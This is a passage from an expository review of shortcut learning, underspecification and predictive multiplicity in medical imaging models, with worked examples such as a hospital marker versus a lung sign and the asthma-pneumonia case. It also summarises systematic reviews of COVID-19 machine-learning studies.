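For each of these, Jones and colleagues describe one association that a model should use and one that it should ignore. Older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease, and a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age because the association will hold in any clinic. In an archive of skin photographs, the rate of cancer may differ between racial groups only because some patients have less access to a dermatologist. A model should ignore that difference if it is meant for a setting with equal access. The two situations look the same in the data, because group predicts disease in both.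 Removing group information from the model would help with the skin photographs but make predictions from the brain scans worse.

The other two mechanisms are harder to repair. If one region refers patients for ultrasound late and another early, the same disease looks different in each, and a network can use traces of the scanner to identify which region an image came from. Jones and colleagues doubt that this problem can be solved in general without better data. Labelling software may also be more accurate on English reports than on Spanish ones, in which case scanner traces predict the software's mistakes. Someone may then have to relabel the images.

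Researchers cannot tell which situation applies from the images and labels alone. Jones and colleagues argue that for any dataset, a researcher can draw different causal diagrams that fit equally well but call for different remedies. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) likewise concludes that images alone do not contain enough information to identify causal links, though they can help when combined with medical knowledge. Most of the missing information is routine detail, such as who was eligible, which machine staff used and what instructions the annotators had.

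Whether a labelling bias affects a model depends on how easily the network can recognise the mislabelled group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an experiment on eleven combinations of dataset and patient group. The researchers relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained ten networks on the corrupted labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels. The corruption made no significant difference when a classifier identified the group with an AUC below 0.9. A network that cannot tell the groups apart must apply one rule to everybody, and most of the labels were correct. As the groups became easier to recognise, performance on the mislabelled group fell further. All the chest X-ray groups were above the 0.9 threshold, with AUCs from 0.92 for age to 0.986 for sex. Rafferty and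 Rajan's classifier identified the source archive of nearly every X-ray, which suggests that hospitals are about as easy to recognise.

### A hospital marker against a lung sign

A learner that always finds the most accurate rule will still go wrong on a biased archive. Suppose half the patients in an archive have a disease. A marker that some hospitals print on their films appears in 90% of diseased cases and 10% of healthy ones. A genuine sign in the lung appears in 75% of diseased cases and 25% of healthy ones. Within each group, the marker and the sign occur independently.

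The likelihood ratio of a feature is how many times as common it is in diseased patients as in healthy ones. It is 9 for the marker and 3 for the lung sign, and 1/9 and 1/3 for their absence. Since half the patients are diseased, the odds of disease start at 1, and multiplying by the two ratios that apply to a patient gives that patient's odds.

| Marker | Lung sign | Odds of disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
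| Present | Present | 9 × 3 = 27 | 96% |
| Present | Absent | 9 × 1/3 = 3 | 75% |
| Absent | Present | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| Absent | Absent | 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27 | 4% |

Regardless of the lung sign, the risk is above 50% when the marker is present and below 50% when it is absent, so the most accurate rule follows the marker and ignores the lung sign. This rule is right for 90% of patients, and more data from the same archive would not change it. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, it is right for only 50%. A rule based on the lung sign alone would be right for 75% in both places, but a developer who compared the two rules on the internal test set would reject it.

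The risks in the table depend partly on the lung sign. Ranking patients by them gives an AUC of 0.945 internally and 0.625 at a hospital that prints the marker on half its films at random. At a hospital that never prints the marker, the ranking depends only on the lung sign and the AUC is 0.75. But no patient there has a predicted risk above 25%, so at a threshold of 50% the model misses every case.

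If the marker is more weakly associated with disease, appearing in 60% of diseased and 40% of healthy cases, its likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the lung sign outweighs it. The most accurate rule then follows the lung sign and is right for 75% of patients in every setting. The marker still distorts the estimated risks. A patient with the lung sign has an estimated risk of 82% with the marker and 67% without it, but the correct figure is 75% where the marker is unrelated to disease. Similarly, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that trained networks' reliance on shortcuts varied with the degree of confounding in the training data.

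A model must use the strong marker to reach the highest accuracy on these data. When two features predict equally well, the choice between them can be arbitrary, a situation called underspecification.

### Why networks favour easy features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible rules a network could learn into nested sets, although a real network does not search through all of them and keep the best. Only some of the rules fit the training data. Of these, some also succeed on an internal test set, and the others are overfitted. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the internal test but fail when the data change in a systematic way.

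Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use position. It could also have classified the training images by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images showed that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network would have kept it from using position, so the same images can lead one kind of network to learn a shortcut but not another.

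They say that the features a network tends to learn depend on its architecture, its training data, its loss function and the method that adjusts its weights. With cross-entropy as the loss function, each image pushes the network's output in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. At the start of training, when every prediction is 0.5, the gap is 0.5 for every image. In the example with the strong marker, a network that has learned the marker has a gap of 0.1 on nine images out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18. The push towards learning the lung sign is then 64% weaker than at the start, and it would shrink to zero if the marker were perfect.

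Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks always learn the easiest solution, which they call the "Principle of Least Effort", a phrase borrowed from linguistics. This claim is close to circular, because the usual evidence that a solution was easy is that the network learned it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) avoided this circularity by constructing datasets in which they could vary a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) separately from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

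In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When each colour was right 90% of the time, a standard image network relied more on the circle if the circle was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was the less reliable of the two. In tests on simple numerical data, linear models showed little of this bias and deeper networks showed more. In photographs of birds, the network similarly relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in an unusual setting.

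This means a network may rely on a marker at 60% and 40%, even though the marker calculation favours the lung sign, if the marker is much easier to extract. Going by size alone, the easiest feature to extract from an X-ray would be the overall contrast of a particular machine, which affects every pixel, rather than a small letter in the corner. Hermann and colleagues used no medical images, so the strength of the effect in X-rays has to be estimated from experiments on medical models, including those for COVID-19. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability in realistic datasets, based on how closely a feature matches the patterns that a given network learns fastest.

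### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A predictor can mislead doctors even when no marker, scanner or second hospital is involved. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were slightly more accurate than logistic regression. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

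The rule accurately described the records. Caruana (2017), who had worked on the models, explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care, which brought their risk of death below that of other patients. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs directly from asthma to death, and another runs from asthma to intensive treatment, which lowers the risk of death.

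Suppose asthma raises the risk of death from 10% to 15% under ordinary care, and intensive care reduces it to 5%. If patients with asthma receive intensive care and all others receive ordinary care, the records will show a risk of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. A hospital that used a model trained on these records to decide whom to treat at home would choose patients with asthma first. Those patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk, and 15% of them would die. Testing the model at another hospital would not have revealed the problem if that hospital also treated asthma patients intensively.

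Caruana reasoned that the neural networks had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, since they had trained on the same records. The researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They knew about the asthma pattern and could try to remove it, but they worried more that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. They also could not collect better data without withholding intensive care from people with asthma.

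A model that people can read makes such a pattern visible but doesn't prevent it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, reports that researchers later applied a more transparent method to the same records and matched the accuracy of the best networks. That model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, which the abstract calls "a true pattern in the data".

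### Does a useful model have to be causal?

Doctors are right to diagnose disease from its effects, such as fever, cough or the white patch that pneumonia causes on an X-ray. One response to the asthma case is to insist that medical models use only causes of the outcome, but taken literally, that would rule out diagnosis by X-ray.

The asthma model failed because it predicted what would happen to patients under their usual treatment, when the hospital needed to know what would happen if it sent them home. That depends on the causal effect of sending them home, which even high predictive accuracy on past records cannot establish. The asthma rule still works well for estimating how many pneumonia patients will die next winter under the same treatment policy.

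A less strict requirement is that a model use only relationships that stay the same across settings. Vallée looks for these in physiology, such as how blood pressure depends on blood flow and arterial resistance. Such relationships need not involve direct causes of the outcome. He treats this stability as neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. A model may transfer well to a slightly different hospital without it, and measurement errors can cause a model to fail even when the relationships it uses are stable.

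Vallée gives the hypothetical example of a system that warns of sudden deterioration, based partly on how staff order laboratory tests. Staff presumably order more tests when a patient worries them, but ordering tests doesn't cause the deterioration. The ordering pattern can be an excellent predictor in the hospital where the system was developed but stop working at another hospital with different routines.

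Discarding a predictor of this kind can make predictions worse. Jones and Glocker prove, assuming unlimited data, that if information about a patient's group improves predictions on the training data, a method that removes it must lose relevant information on any test data with the same distribution. This result helps explain why comparisons on internal test sets have found no consistent benefit from such methods. Removing the information can help only if the association will weaken or disappear when the model is used.

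In the marker example, ignoring the strong marker means 15 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients wherever the marker keeps its meaning. If it keeps its meaning at a share *q* of hospitals and is worthless at the others, the marker rule is right for an average of (50 + 40*q*)% of patients, which beats the lung sign's 75% when *q* is above 62.5%. Few doctors would accept that gamble, though, because the errors would be concentrated at the hospitals where the marker is worthless, and half the patients there would get the wrong diagnosis. Even where the marker works, the rule misses every diseased patient who lacks it.

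Estimating *q* means forecasting how people and institutions will behave. *From Hume to Wuhan* (Vega, 2021) relates this to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. A forecast of the next US president's sex based only on the list of previous presidents would give a woman no chance, but knowing how parties choose their candidates could improve it. Even associations rooted in biology depend on circumstances. A classifier trained before December 2019 to sort chest X-rays into known respiratory diseases would have assigned patients with COVID-19 to one of those diseases, because it had no category for the new one.

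A hospital can therefore make good use of a non-causal predictor if it knows what produces the association, has reason to think that process will continue, and does not use the predictions to change that process. For example, staff who know that a warning system relies on test orders can recheck the system when the ordering policy changes. If they don't know why a marker predicts disease, they won't know which changes at the hospital should prompt a recheck.

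## Retraining the same model: the evidence for underspecification

Training the same network twice on the same images, with different random seeds, produces two different networks. Many sets of weights give a large network almost equally low loss, so two runs that start with different weights usually end with different weights. The two networks may perform differently at another hospital even if they get the same score on the internal test set, though most developers would then treat them as interchangeable. Researchers can check for this without new training data by training the same model several times and comparing the results.

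### Many models with one score

D'Amour and colleagues use "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a model. They call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose R(f) is the expected loss of a model *f* on new cases from the same source as the training data. The models that the pipeline could acceptably return form the set

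F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest loss that any model of this design can reach and ε is a difference too small to matter. The pipeline returns one member of this set. If the members behave differently elsewhere, the seed partly decides how the model will treat patients there.

Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model for the archive has to use a feature that will fail elsewhere. In the marker calculation, for example, the hospital-marker rule was right for 90% of patients and the lung-sign rule for only 75%, so the lung-sign rule was not in F*. Suppose instead that the marker and the lung sign had appeared in exactly the same patients. A network could then have used either, or any mixture, with the same loss. At a hospital that printed the marker at random, a network that used only the lung sign would have been as accurate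 as before, while one that used only the marker would have been no better than chance.

A developer facing a structural conflict has to give up some internal accuracy to get a model that works elsewhere. If the pipeline is underspecified instead, it can already produce a model that does well in both places, so the developer could in principle keep retraining until they got one.

Retraining can help to tell the situations apart, since a structural conflict would make all the versions fail alike. But the same result could occur without a structural conflict, because every seed might lead to the same easy shortcut even though an equally accurate alternative exists. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* suggests that this can happen. Its method trains several models under a constraint that forces each to find different predictive features, and standard training misses most of the features they find.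 Changing the seed therefore explores only part of F*, so retraining experiments probably underestimate how much its members differ.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

Nobody can list all the good solutions of a network with millions of weights, but D'Amour and colleagues include an example with only two adjustable numbers. It is a standard model of an epidemic in a population of *N* people, of whom *S* are still susceptible and *I* are infectious:

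dS/dt = −β · S · I / N

dI/dt = β · S · I / N − I / D

Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day.

A disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 and 5 infectious days has an early growth rate of 0.3 − 1/5 = 0.1 per day. A disease with a transmission rate of 0.15 and 20 infectious days has the same growth rate, since 0.15 − 1/20 = 0.1. In both cases infections double about every seven days, so an analyst who fits the model to the first weeks of case counts cannot tell which disease it is.

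The two epidemics later diverge. At the start, each infectious person infects βD others on average, which is 1.5 for the first disease and 3 for the second. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/(βD), and the infectious share at that moment is

1 − (1 + ln βD) / (βD)

This gives a peak of 6.3% of the population infectious at once for the first disease and 30.0% for the second. In a city of a million people, that would be 63,000 or 300,000 people.

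When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by the kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, the result depended on the starting value of *D*. More case counts from the early phase would hardly help. Even after 5% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.085 and 0.0925, a difference that irregular reporting could easily hide. The analyst needs other information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

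### The retraining protocol

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in larger models by training each model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal scores on held-out data, then ran stress tests on all of them. If the scores vary much more on a stress test than on the held-out data, the training pipeline does not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

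*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, describes three kinds of stress test that researchers use. In a subgroup analysis, they examine the model's behaviour on part of the data, such as patients with one skin type. In a shift evaluation, they test the model on data from a different distribution, such as images from a new camera. In a contrastive evaluation, they change one aspect of an input and see whether the output changes when it should not.

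The clearest results came from everyday photographs. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary of the project for a general audience, describes fifty copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random seed. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test photographs. When the researchers pixelated or blurred the photographs, the spread in performance between copies grew, on some tests by orders of magnitude. A copy that handled one kind of damage well could handle another badly, so passing one stress test was weak evidence that a copy would pass another.

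### Retinal and skin photographs

For the first medical case, D'Amour and colleagues used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They trained it ten times and tested all ten versions on 3,712 images like those used in training and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the images from the new type of camera than on the others.

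Some extra variation was expected, because a sample of 287 images has about 3.6 times as much sampling noise as one of 3,712. The researchers therefore tested whether the small sample alone could explain the extra spread, and found that it would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.007). This is reasonable evidence that the seed affected how well the network performed on images from the new camera, although it comes from one camera and ten training runs.

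The second case was a network that identifies common skin conditions from photographs, again trained ten times. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy within individual skin types was less stable, most notably for type IV (p = 0.03) on a scale from the palest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). D'Amour and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory, and it is much weaker evidence than the retinal result. Testing four skin types separately gives an 11% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck alone, if the tests are independent. According to D'Amour and Heller, laypersons trained by dermatologists estimated the skin types from old photographs and may have made mistakes.

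The differences between versions were modest in both imaging experiments, and in neither did some versions work while others failed. A developer who had picked any one of the ten retinal networks would probably have noticed nothing unusual. Even so, the experiments establish that some medically relevant behaviour varied by chance among versions that scored well on held-out patients.

### Kidney injury and genetic risk

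The kidney experiment is a real counterpart to Vallée's hypothetical warning system, which relied on how staff order laboratory tests. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors recognise mainly from blood tests. A model that predicts it from electronic records can use signs of the patient's physiology, such as a rising creatinine level, or signs of hospital routine, such as a blood test taken in the middle of the night.

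D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. They altered the recorded test times and the panel of laboratory tests in patients' records, then compared each version's predictions before and after. The predictions changed more in some versions than in others, so the versions relied on hospital routine to different degrees despite having similar internal scores. Some predictions crossed the warning threshold, so the alteration would have changed what the doctor saw.

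Altering the records is an artificial test, because no real hospital differs from the original only in the timing of its blood tests, and a patient tested at another hour might also have received different care. The experiment measures what each version depends on, but not how many patients it would misjudge at a particular new hospital. The versions also used different network designs, so the seed was not responsible for all the variation.

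The last medical example is a polygenic risk score, which involves no deep network. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together in clusters, so several variants in a cluster predict the trait about equally well, and geneticists usually pick one to represent the rest. Which one they pick hardly matters in the population that supplied the data. But variants that are inherited together in one population may not be in another, and the chosen variant can then stop being a good indicator of the one that affects the eye.

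D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by choosing the representatives at random, then tested them on two groups from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The groups were labelled "British" and "non-British" according to each participant's genetic similarity to a typical White British participant. The correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was 0.135, so performance in the "British" group accounted for less than 2% of the variation in performance in the other.

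A low correlation was to be expected because the researchers had made 1,000 scores that all did about equally well in the "British" group, and when internal results are nearly tied, their order is mostly noise. A researcher who has already selected good candidates therefore cannot use the internal test to choose the one that will transfer best. Internal performance is still useful for ruling out poor candidates, since a score that predicted nothing in one group would be unlikely to do well in the other. With 1,000 scores instead of 10 or 15 models, this is also the least likely of the medical results to be due to chance in a few training runs.

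### How much of a failure the seed can explain

The retraining experiments measure the spread in performance between models, but an external failure is usually a drop in average performance. If ten networks had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.91 at the development hospital and between 0.78 and 0.82 at another, a paper on underspecification could fairly report that the spread had doubled. But every network would have lost at least 0.07, and most of the drop would have a cause other than the random seed, such as a new scanner or a shortcut that all ten had learned.

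Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread in scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. With fifty networks, it narrows to 0.84 to 1.25 times the estimate.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected a larger set of internal test results from studies that trained medical imaging models with different seeds. The standard deviation of the score across seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. The largest value was for the AUC of a network trained on only 274 cases to detect cancer in lymph nodes. The rebuilt CheXNet lost more than twice that much AUC at Mount Sinai (0.055), and it had trained on a vastly larger archive, where the seed should matter less. Scores may vary more between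 seeds at a new hospital than in internal tests, as they did on the new retinal camera, but the comparison still suggests that an unlucky seed was not the main reason for the drop at Mount Sinai.

The seed matters more in comparisons between methods. Suppose each of two methods has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, about the middle of the range that Sanchez and colleagues found. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.4 points. If one method leads by 1 point, there is roughly a 24% chance that the other is better on average, even with an unlimited number of test patients. A larger test set reduces the variation due to the choice of patients, but not the variation due to the seed.

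With a realistic number of patients, both kinds of luck add up. In Sanchez and colleagues' simulations, a method had to lead by more than 3 points to support a confident claim that it was better, and with fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead left more than a 5% chance that the claim was false. Their estimates of the spread come from datasets of a few hundred cases. They say larger datasets would probably show less spread, but they expect differences within subgroups, such as one hospital or one sex, to remain substantial.

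### Different risks for the same patient

Two models with the same accuracy can disagree about many patients. If each model labels patients "diseased" or "healthy" and is wrong about 10% of them, the two will disagree about no patients when they make the same mistakes and about 20% when they make entirely different ones. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity.

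In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to measure how often a diagnosis depends on the choice of network. They used five collections of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and X-rays. For each combination of collection and network design, they trained 50 networks that started from the same pretrained weights, except for random values in the last layer. The share of images on which at least two of the 50 networks disagreed ranged from 1.2% in one combination, for blood cells, to 50% in another, for breast ultrasounds.

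These shares count any image on which the 50 networks did not all give the same answer. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, in which case two networks picked at random would disagree about it only 4% of the time. The share can also only grow as researchers train more networks. It is a good measure of how many patients could have received a different answer, but it can greatly overstate how many would receive one if the hospital retrained its model once. For a single retraining, Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that two networks from a well-calibrated group disagree about as often as each is wrong. Two networks that are each wrong for 10% of patients should then disagree about roughly 10%.

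The paper's title calls the networks "equally valid", which slightly overstates the result. In the main comparison, statistical tests could distinguish only two networks from the best of their group, but measured accuracy within some groups differed widely, by up to 16% for breast ultrasound. Tests that cannot separate networks this far apart are based on too few patients to detect differences that doctors would care about. Some of the 50 networks were probably worse than others, but the developer would have had no reliable way of knowing which, because networks that did well on the validation set often did badly on the test set.

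A more flexible model is not necessarily less stable. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of one design, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On breast ultrasounds, the larger version raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but 5.2% of the images moved between unanimous and disputed, so switching to the larger version would have exposed some patients to arbitrary predictions and spared others.

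Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, studied predicted risks instead of diagnoses and judged flexible models less favourably. They simulated patients whose true risks they knew, trained each type of model 100 times, and measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. They drew new training patients for every run in one set, and kept the same patients and changed only the random seed in another. The figures below give these widths, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

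| Model | New patients each time, 500 patients | New patients each time, 5,000 patients | Same 500 patients, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting method | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random stepwise fitting | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 |

With 500 patients, all of these models were right for 73% to 74% of test patients, so the usual scores did not reveal the differences. Miller and Blume conclude that the seed alone can cause as much variation in a network's predictions as a new set of patients, but their figures for 500 patients don't support this. The seed caused 13.7 points of variation, a little over a quarter of the 49.1 points caused by a new set of patients. Most of the instability in that case came from having too few patients, the problem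 Riley and colleagues' sample-size calculations address. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines individual instability as the difference between a model's prediction and that of a model developed on another sample of similar size.

The logistic regression in the second row of the table has six weights and a single best solution, but its predictions still varied by 8.3 points with the seed because the random fitting method stops near that solution without reaching it. Some of the networks' variation may have the same cause, rather than coming from the seed choosing among many good solutions. More careful training would then reduce it. The simulation also favoured logistic regression because it generated the outcomes from a logistic model. On data with a more complicated pattern, a network might have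 predicted well enough to justify its extra variability.

An unstable risk estimate does not always change a treatment decision. Miller and Blume measured the instability of decisions separately, as the share of pairs of retrained models whose estimates for the same patient fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. They applied both measures to records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients. With a threshold of about 7%, a patient whose estimate moves between 20% and 40% is always classed as high-risk, although a doctor who saw both estimates might not trust either one.

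A range of 49 points can reverse decisions even for patients whose true risk is nowhere near the threshold. Small changes also reverse decisions for patients almost exactly at the threshold, but there either decision may be defensible, and two doctors might also disagree. A hospital that retrained such a model could change its advice to many patients when nothing about them had changed. Miller and Blume cite a clinical example from Lopez-Martinez and colleagues (2022), in which repeated training on identical data produced significantly different rankings of the patients at highest risk. This would matter wherever a hospital gives scarce care to the patients ranked highest.

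Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argues that reporting disagreement between equally accurate models could help developers comply with the accuracy provisions of the European Union's AI Act. One proposed measure is a conflict ratio, which records how far the models disagree about each person. Reporting this ratio alongside overall accuracy would show for which people the overall figure is least informative.

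Lockfisch and colleagues tested their models on patients from the same source as the training data, as did Miller and Blume. Their results show that individual predictions can be arbitrary for such patients, but are only indirect evidence about failure at other hospitals. Agreement between models does not guarantee that they will work at other hospitals either. In Lockfisch and colleagues' experiments, all 50 networks sometimes gave the same wrong diagnosis, and further retraining would not have flagged those patients. Similarly, if every network learned the same shortcut regardless of its random seed, the networks would agree at the first hospital and fail together at the next.

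## What systematic reviews found in the COVID-19 literature

In 2020, hundreds of teams trained similar networks on a small number of public collections of COVID-19 images, and many reported excellent scores on their own test sets. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* (Vega, Schneider and Satagopam, 2023) cites a count of 30,000 coronavirus papers in the first seven months of that year, over 1,000 of which mentioned machine learning or a related term in the title or abstract. Systematic reviewers set out to check the machine learning studies as a whole. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance what to search for and which studies to include, then extract the same facts from each included study.

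### From 2,212 studies to none

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts et al., 2021) reviewed studies of new machine learning models that diagnosed COVID-19, or predicted its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. The search covered papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 in two databases of medical journals and three preprint servers. It found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 also passed a quality screen. The reviewers judged that none of the models in these 62 studies was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

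The 62 studies had already passed a quality screen, so they were presumably among the better ones. The other 353 were excluded before the full review, and some may have described a good model badly. *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, a news article from the University of Cambridge, which led the work, opens with the broader claim that none of more than 300 models was suitable for detecting or diagnosing the disease. For most of those models, the only evidence for this claim is that the paper failed the screen. The claim is still sound advice to hospitals, since nobody should use a model they can't check.

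Reviewers could rarely run the models themselves. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* reports that only one in five of the models Roberts and colleagues reviewed came with shared code.

### How reviewers rate the risk of bias

Reviewers usually assess risk of bias with PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool. A study is at high risk of bias if its design or analysis is likely to make the reported performance differ from what the model would achieve in the patients it is meant for. PROBAST has 20 questions in four domains. *Machine Learning in Predicting Tooth Loss* lists the domains and the number of questions in each. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

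| Domain | Questions | What could go wrong in a COVID-19 imaging study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 | The cases are hospital patients and the controls are healthy volunteers |
| Predictors | 3 | Staff used portable machines for the cases and fixed ones for the controls |
| Outcome | 6 | A laboratory test settled the diagnosis for some patients, and the scan itself for others |
| Analysis | 9 | The study had too few patients, or nobody checked calibration |

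As *Systematic review of risk prediction models for sepsis-associated brain dysfunction* explains, a study is rated high risk overall if any of the four domains is high risk, low risk if all four are low risk, and unclear otherwise. A study with an independent 80% chance of a low-risk rating in each domain would therefore have only a 41% chance of a low-risk rating overall.

A high risk-of-bias rating means that a model's published score is probably too good. It doesn't mean that the model is useless, and it doesn't measure how far the score would fall.

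### Children, countries and copied images

Several of the datasets Roberts and colleagues examined used X-rays of adults as the COVID-19 cases and X-rays of children as the controls. Children's chests look different from adults', so a network can separate the two groups without using any signs of the disease. Roberts told the university that such a model would be useful only for distinguishing children from adults.

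The problem is harder to spot if only some of the controls are children. Suppose every COVID-19 patient is an adult and 60% of the controls are children. A network that recognises children perfectly, but can't distinguish adults with COVID-19 from adults without it, will correctly rank every patient-control pair that includes a child and half of the other pairs. Its AUC will be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but it would be 0.5 in a clinic for adults.

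Country can work in the same way as age. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) lists an early CT model that its developers tested on cases from China and controls from the United States. Its C index, which is the same as the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.996. The developers had used external data, as methodologists recommend, but any difference between Chinese and American scanners would have helped the model separate cases from controls. Wynants and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias.

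The choice of controls also determines which conditions a model learns to tell apart. Vega's point about pre-pandemic classifiers, which had no category for COVID-19, also applies to COVID-19 detectors. A patient with tuberculosis may be classified as a COVID-19 case because the model has no category for tuberculosis, and a patient with both diseases has no correct category.

Another problem was what the Cambridge team called "Frankenstein datasets". People merged public collections, added images and released the result under a new name, often without recording where each image came from. A researcher could then train a model on one collection and test it on another without realising that the second contained the first. Suppose a collection of 200 images is later reissued with 100 new ones. If a network is trained on the original 200 and tested on all 300, two thirds of the test images were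 in its training data. If it classifies all of those correctly and 70% of the new ones, it will score 90%. This is data leakage through duplicates, but the researcher may have split the data correctly and have no way of finding the copies.

Small samples were the most common flaw in the largest review. One early model on Wynants and colleagues' list, for diagnosing COVID-19 pneumonia at a fever clinic in China, used 18 predictors but had only 26 patients with the disease in its development data. That is 1.4 cases per predictor, below even the old rule of thumb of 10. The model had a C index of 0.94 in a test on 32 later patients.

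In their April 2020 update, Wynants and colleagues also found that most reports did not describe the study population or how doctors were meant to use the model. If a report omits the patients' ages, readers can't tell whether the controls were children.

### The living review and its 731 entries

Wynants and colleagues ran a living review of COVID-19 prediction models, updating it as new papers appeared. It covered all kinds of models, not just those based on images. The April 2020 update included 66 models, 34 of them diagnostic models based on images, and none had a low risk of bias. By the third update the total had risen to 232. *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis*, a notice about that update, reports that quality was gradually improving but that still no model had a low risk of bias.

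The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues, with a search up to 17 February 2021, covers 731 new models or validations of existing ones. Of these, 125 were diagnostic, including 75 based on images. Laboratory tests were widely available by then, so the team stopped appraising diagnostic models and assessed only the 606 prognostic entries. They rated 545 at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Samples were too small in 408 (67%), and the evaluation of performance was inappropriate or incomplete in 338 (56%). The 29 low-risk entries were all prognostic, so they are not evidence that diagnostic imaging models improved.

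Five models or families of models performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias: QCovid, the PRIEST score, Carr's model, the ISARIC4C Deterioration model and the Xie model. All five are prognostic. According to Maastricht University's *COVID precise*, large and representative datasets slowly became more common, but most studies remained at high risk of bias because of poor methods that better teaching, funding and publishing practices could have prevented.

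Among the low-risk studies, the C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in those that developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in those that tested an existing model on outside data. The two groups contain different models and outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one model lost. But it suggests that careful methods don't guarantee good performance elsewhere, which fits the view that overfitting is only part of the explanation.

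### Twelve better papers, and nine usable datasets

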